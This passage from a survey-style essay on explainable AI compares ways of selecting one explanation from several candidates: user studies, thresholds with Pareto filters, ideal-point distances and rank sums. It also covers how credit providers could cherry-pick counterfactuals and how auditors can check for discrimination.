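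They first ran the tasks on simulated users (small decision trees trained on ten examples) and used the results to predict 17 differences between the kinds of explanation. They then recruited 287 people and analysed the answers of the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, in another story about aliens, and answered 30 questions.

In the forbidden-feature task, which resembles an audit, faithful explanations beat each of the other three (p < 0.01). The model often used the forbidden feature only slightly (attribution around 0.05), and a short explanation can leave such a feature out.

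In the counterfactual task, the model's output followed a long trend with small waves on top. A faithful attribution describes the slope of the nearest wave, while a robust one describes the trend, which is more useful for predicting the effect of a large change. Robust explanations did best with simulated users, but across all human participants they significantly outperformed only the short explanations, not the faithful ones.

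Of the 17 predicted differences, 7 were significant among all participants, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Among the top-scoring half of each group, 13 were significant. But the groups had a median of ten people, so each half had only about five. Keeping only the best scorers also makes a group look more uniform than it is, which exaggerates significance. The researchers also chose to include questions on which the predicted explanation had helped the simulated users most. The study therefore shows that the best explanation can depend on the task, but not how large the effect would be in ordinary use.

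Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested existing attribution methods on image classifiers. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and an explanation, and then predicted its output for new images without one. They did this three times, with five images to study and seven to predict. Utility is their accuracy divided by that of people who never saw explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped. After screening, there were about 240 participants for each of three problems:

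| Method | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky-or-wolf problem tests bias detection, because the model relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, helped most there. The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods on that problem but tied for the best on leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that attributions show which parts of an image the model uses but not what it detects there, and the two foxes look alike in the parts that matter. If so, no selection rule would help, because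 every candidate in a Pareto set of attributions would have the same limitation.

They also found that a standard faithfulness score did not predict utility, and the relation may even be slightly negative. With six methods per problem, this is weak evidence that faithfulness reduces utility, but it is a good reason not to choose an explanation by a single faithfulness score.

Tadesse and colleagues summarise the two studies in a table of preferences: faithfulness over low complexity for auditing, robustness over faithfulness for counterfactual reasoning, and smoothness over faithfulness for detecting bias. The evidence for the first is good. The second holds only among the top-scoring participants. The third is an interpretation, since Colin and colleagues compared methods and did not measure or vary smoothness. Even a correct table would only rank the measures by importance, and a weighted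 sum needs numerical weights. The explanations in the Sim2Real study were extremes, such as attributions that never change, so a user can't determine from the results whether faithfulness should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.9.

### Thresholds and a Pareto filter

Setting a minimum threshold takes less information than setting a weight, because the user only has to say what would be unacceptable. Ofek and Somech (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, combine thresholds with a Pareto filter. Their system explains why an algorithm grouped certain data points into a cluster by finding conditions that most of those points share. It measures coverage (the share of the cluster that meets the conditions), separation error (the share of the points meeting the conditions that belong to other clusters), and conciseness (1 divided by the number of conditions).

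One example concerns a cluster in the Adult dataset, which describes people and their incomes:

| Explanation | Coverage | Separation error | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age 16–48, education level 4–13, not a husband | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 2. Age 16–35, education level 4–13 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 3. Age 16–53, education level 4–14, works 10–72 hours | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The user requires coverage of at least 0.8, separation error of at most 0.05 and conciseness of at least 0.33. All three explanations meet these thresholds, but explanation 2 dominates explanation 3, so the user still has to choose between explanations 1 and 2. Raising the coverage threshold to 0.97 would leave only explanation 1, raising the conciseness threshold to 0.5 would leave only explanation 2, and doing both would leave none.

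Thresholds can also exclude a good explanation by a tiny margin. Explanation 1 has the best coverage, and its separation error is 20 out of 390 points, or 0.051. It passes only because the example rounds this to 0.05, so a program that didn't round would reject it.

The order of the two steps doesn't affect the result. If one explanation dominates another that meets every threshold, it must meet them too, so an acceptable explanation can only be dominated by another acceptable one. Cluster-Explorer can therefore apply the coverage and conciseness thresholds during its search, which saves a lot of time because it doesn't build long explanations or ones that cover few points.

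### Distance to an ideal point

The ideal-point method needs no preferences from the user. It combines the best score on each measure into an imaginary perfect explanation and selects the real one closest to it. For A, B and C, the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9). A falls short of it by 0 and 0.8, B by 0.4 and 0.5, and C by 0.8 and 0. The result depends on how we turn these shortfalls into one distance:

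| Distance | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan (sum of the shortfalls) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A or C |
| Euclidean (straight line) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | B |
| Chebyshev (largest shortfall) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |

Minimising the Manhattan distance is the same as maximising the unweighted sum of the scores, so like every weighted sum, it does not select B. The other two distances penalise a single large shortfall more heavily, so they favour balanced explanations.

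The units also affect the result. If we express conciseness as a percentage, A is 80 from the ideal point, B is about 50 and C is 0.8, so we choose C. The method has no explicit weights, but the scales of the measures act as weights.

### Nine methods for counterfactuals

Stepka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A Multi-Criteria Approach for Selecting an Explanation from the Set of Counterfactuals*, use the ideal-point method to choose among counterfactuals from nine existing methods, including DiCE. They first remove counterfactuals that don't change the prediction, then those that alter something a person can't change, such as race, and then the dominated ones. Their measures are proximity (how close the counterfactual is to the original input), feasibility (how close it is to real examples) and discriminative power (the share of nearby examples that the model puts in the desired class).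 They rescale these measures before calculating distances to the ideal point.

For one person in the Adult dataset, the nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals. Of these, 77 changed the prediction, 59 also passed the test for unchangeable features, and 13 were undominated. The ideal-point method selected a counterfactual that changes only the person's capital gain, from 0 to 17,327. Some of the other 12 may have been easier to act on, but none of the three measures records how hard a change is for a particular person.

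The experiments used neural networks trained on Adult, German (credit), Compas (reoffending) and Fico (credit), with 100 or 250 test cases each. On average, the filters removed 88% of the candidates before the final choice. Stepka and colleagues then ranked their approach and the nine methods on seven measures and averaged the ranks. The table shows the results for the version that uses the Manhattan distance; lower is better in every column.

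| Dataset | Average rank, pooled | Average rank, best single method | Features changed, pooled | Features changed, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.86 | 3.00 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| German | 1.86 | 2.71 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Compas | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Fico | 2.57 | 2.71 | 7.3 | 1.9 |

The pooled approach has the best average rank on every dataset, but the comparison favours it because it selects on three of the seven measures and its filters are meant to ensure two more, coverage and actionability. It does not select for the number of changed features, and DiCE did better on that measure on every dataset. On the German dataset, an applicant following the pooled approach's advice would have to change about six features instead of two. Still, picking a counterfactual from the pool at random was never better on any measure, so the selection method added something beyond having more counterfactuals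 to choose from.

The researchers also simulated users with 136 weightings of the three selection measures. On Adult, the pooled approach did better than all nine individual methods under about 85% of these weightings. That figure is not an estimate of the share of people the choice would suit, because the weightings are a regular grid rather than a sample of real preferences. The comparison also covered only the nine methods' own results, not the other candidates in the pool. A user who knew their weights could apply them to the whole pool and would always do at least as well by those weights. There was no test with people, although Stepka and colleagues cite two user studies in which people preferred counterfactuals that score well on average across several criteria.

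### When dominated candidates decide

GNN-MOExp chooses among Pareto-optimal explanations by their sum of ranks. This sum doesn't depend on the measures' units, but candidates that nobody would want can change which explanation the method selects.

Suppose that P scores (10, 1) and Q scores (8, 3), with higher scores better. Each is best on one measure, so their rank sums tie at 3. We can break the tie either way by adding a dominated candidate. The ideal-point method has the same weakness if we rescale each measure by the range of scores among the candidates:

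| Candidate added | Rank sums of P and Q | Rescaled distances of P and Q | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | tie |
| (9, 0), which P dominates | 3 and 4 | 0.67 and 1 | P |
| (7, 2), which Q dominates | 4 and 3 | 1 and 0.67 | Q |

The candidate (9, 0) pushes Q down to third place on the first measure. It also widens the range of the second measure from 2 to 3, so P's shortfall on that measure counts for less.

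For the ideal-point method, the solution is to fix the scales in advance, for example from the range of scores in earlier data. For rank sums, the dominated candidates can be removed before ranking, but with two measures the remaining explanations all tie. Their order on one measure is the reverse of their order on the other, so with $n$ explanations and no equal scores, the one that ranks $i$-th on the first measure ranks $(n+1-i)$-th on the second, and every rank sum is $n+1$. The dominated candidates alone therefore determine which explanation wins. In the earlier example, A, B and C would tie without D. Including D gave B the lowest rank sum because D is more faithful than C and more concise than A, but worse than B on both measures.

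This applies to GNN-MOExp because it has two measures. If its search generates many poor subgraphs of one kind, the user can see a different explanation even if the Pareto set stays the same.

### Showing several explanations

A user who sees several explanations can apply knowledge that the measures leave out. This works especially well for counterfactuals. An applicant doesn't need to understand discriminative power to know that they can work ten more hours but can't get a degree this year. If each counterfactual does change the prediction, the applicant can choose any of them without being misled about whether it does.

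Attributions are different, because nobody can tell whether a list of numbers is faithful just by looking at it. A user who chooses among three attributions may pick the one that confirms what they already believe. Colin and colleagues similarly warn that liking an explanation doesn't make a person better at predicting the model. It seems safer to set a minimum for faithfulness first, then let the user choose by length or level of detail.

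Stepka and colleagues object to showing large sets because people choose worse when they have too many options. A practical compromise is to show the best explanation on each measure and one balanced explanation, and let people ask for more. This means showing all of A, B and C, but at most four explanations when there are 13 counterfactuals and three measures. Showing only the extremes would be a mistake because, as Osika and colleagues caution, the best solution for a single objective may not be the most suitable one.

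### Who should choose?

A developer who is debugging a model has no reason to choose a flattering explanation, but a bank that has to justify a refusal may have one. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the procedure that the provider is supposed to follow. In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000. Five counterfactuals would lead to approval:

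| Counterfactual | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | 30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | 35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | 30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the lender has to report counterfactual 1, which reveals that gender played a part. A lender who has seen the list can instead claim to use distance, another respectable measure, and report counterfactual 3. Requiring a Pareto-optimal explanation would not prevent this, because counterfactuals 1 and 3 are both Pareto-optimal on the two measures.

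The distances also depend on the other candidates, because the example rescales income and age by their ranges in the list. Without counterfactuals 2 and 5, the highest age would be 32 instead of 35, and the one-year change in counterfactual 3 would count for more. Its distance would rise to 1.12, and counterfactual 1 would be best on both measures. Counterfactuals 2 and 5 both require larger changes in income and age than counterfactual 3, so they are useful only to a lender who wants to justify counterfactual 3.

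Hinns and colleagues found that auditors can rarely detect this kind of cherry-picking from the explanations, even when they have full access to the procedure. Changing a method's settings or random starting point often affects proximity, plausibility and the number of changed features more than cherry-picking does. Reproducing the reported explanation doesn't rule out cherry-picking either, because a lender could try many random starting points and disclose only the one that gave a convenient result. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards.

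Fixing the rule in advance helps, but the rule has to cover more than the final choice. It should specify the measures, their scales, how to break ties, and the explanation method with its settings, including the random starting point. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) lists other ways a provider can influence an explanation, such as the choice of reference data and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. A provider could also try several rules on past cases and commit to the most flattering one, so a regulator or another independent party should set the rule or at least approve it.

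Selection can also start before the Pareto set exists. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that DiCE lets the provider specify which features may appear in a counterfactual. If the provider leaves out gender and race, no counterfactual will reveal discrimination. Similarly, *Fairwashing* (2019) presents an algorithm that lists many plausible rule-based surrogates for a model, from which a dishonest company could pick one that looks fair.

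The right filter depends on who will use the explanation. In the Adult example, Stepka and colleagues removed 18 counterfactuals that changed the prediction but altered race, sex or native country, and 17 of them altered race. Removing them makes sense for advice, because nobody can act on them, but an auditor would want to see them. They are a clear reason to check whether race alone changes the prediction, though they don't prove it does, since they may alter other features too.

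Disclosing the alternatives therefore makes most sense if different people receive different parts of the set. The applicant could get a few counterfactuals to act on, and the auditor could get all the candidates, including those the filters removed. Neither can tell from a list whether the provider left something out. However, an auditor with access to the model doesn't have to rely on the list or prove that anyone cherry-picked. The auditor can test whether gender alone decides a case by changing only the applicant's gender and running the model again.
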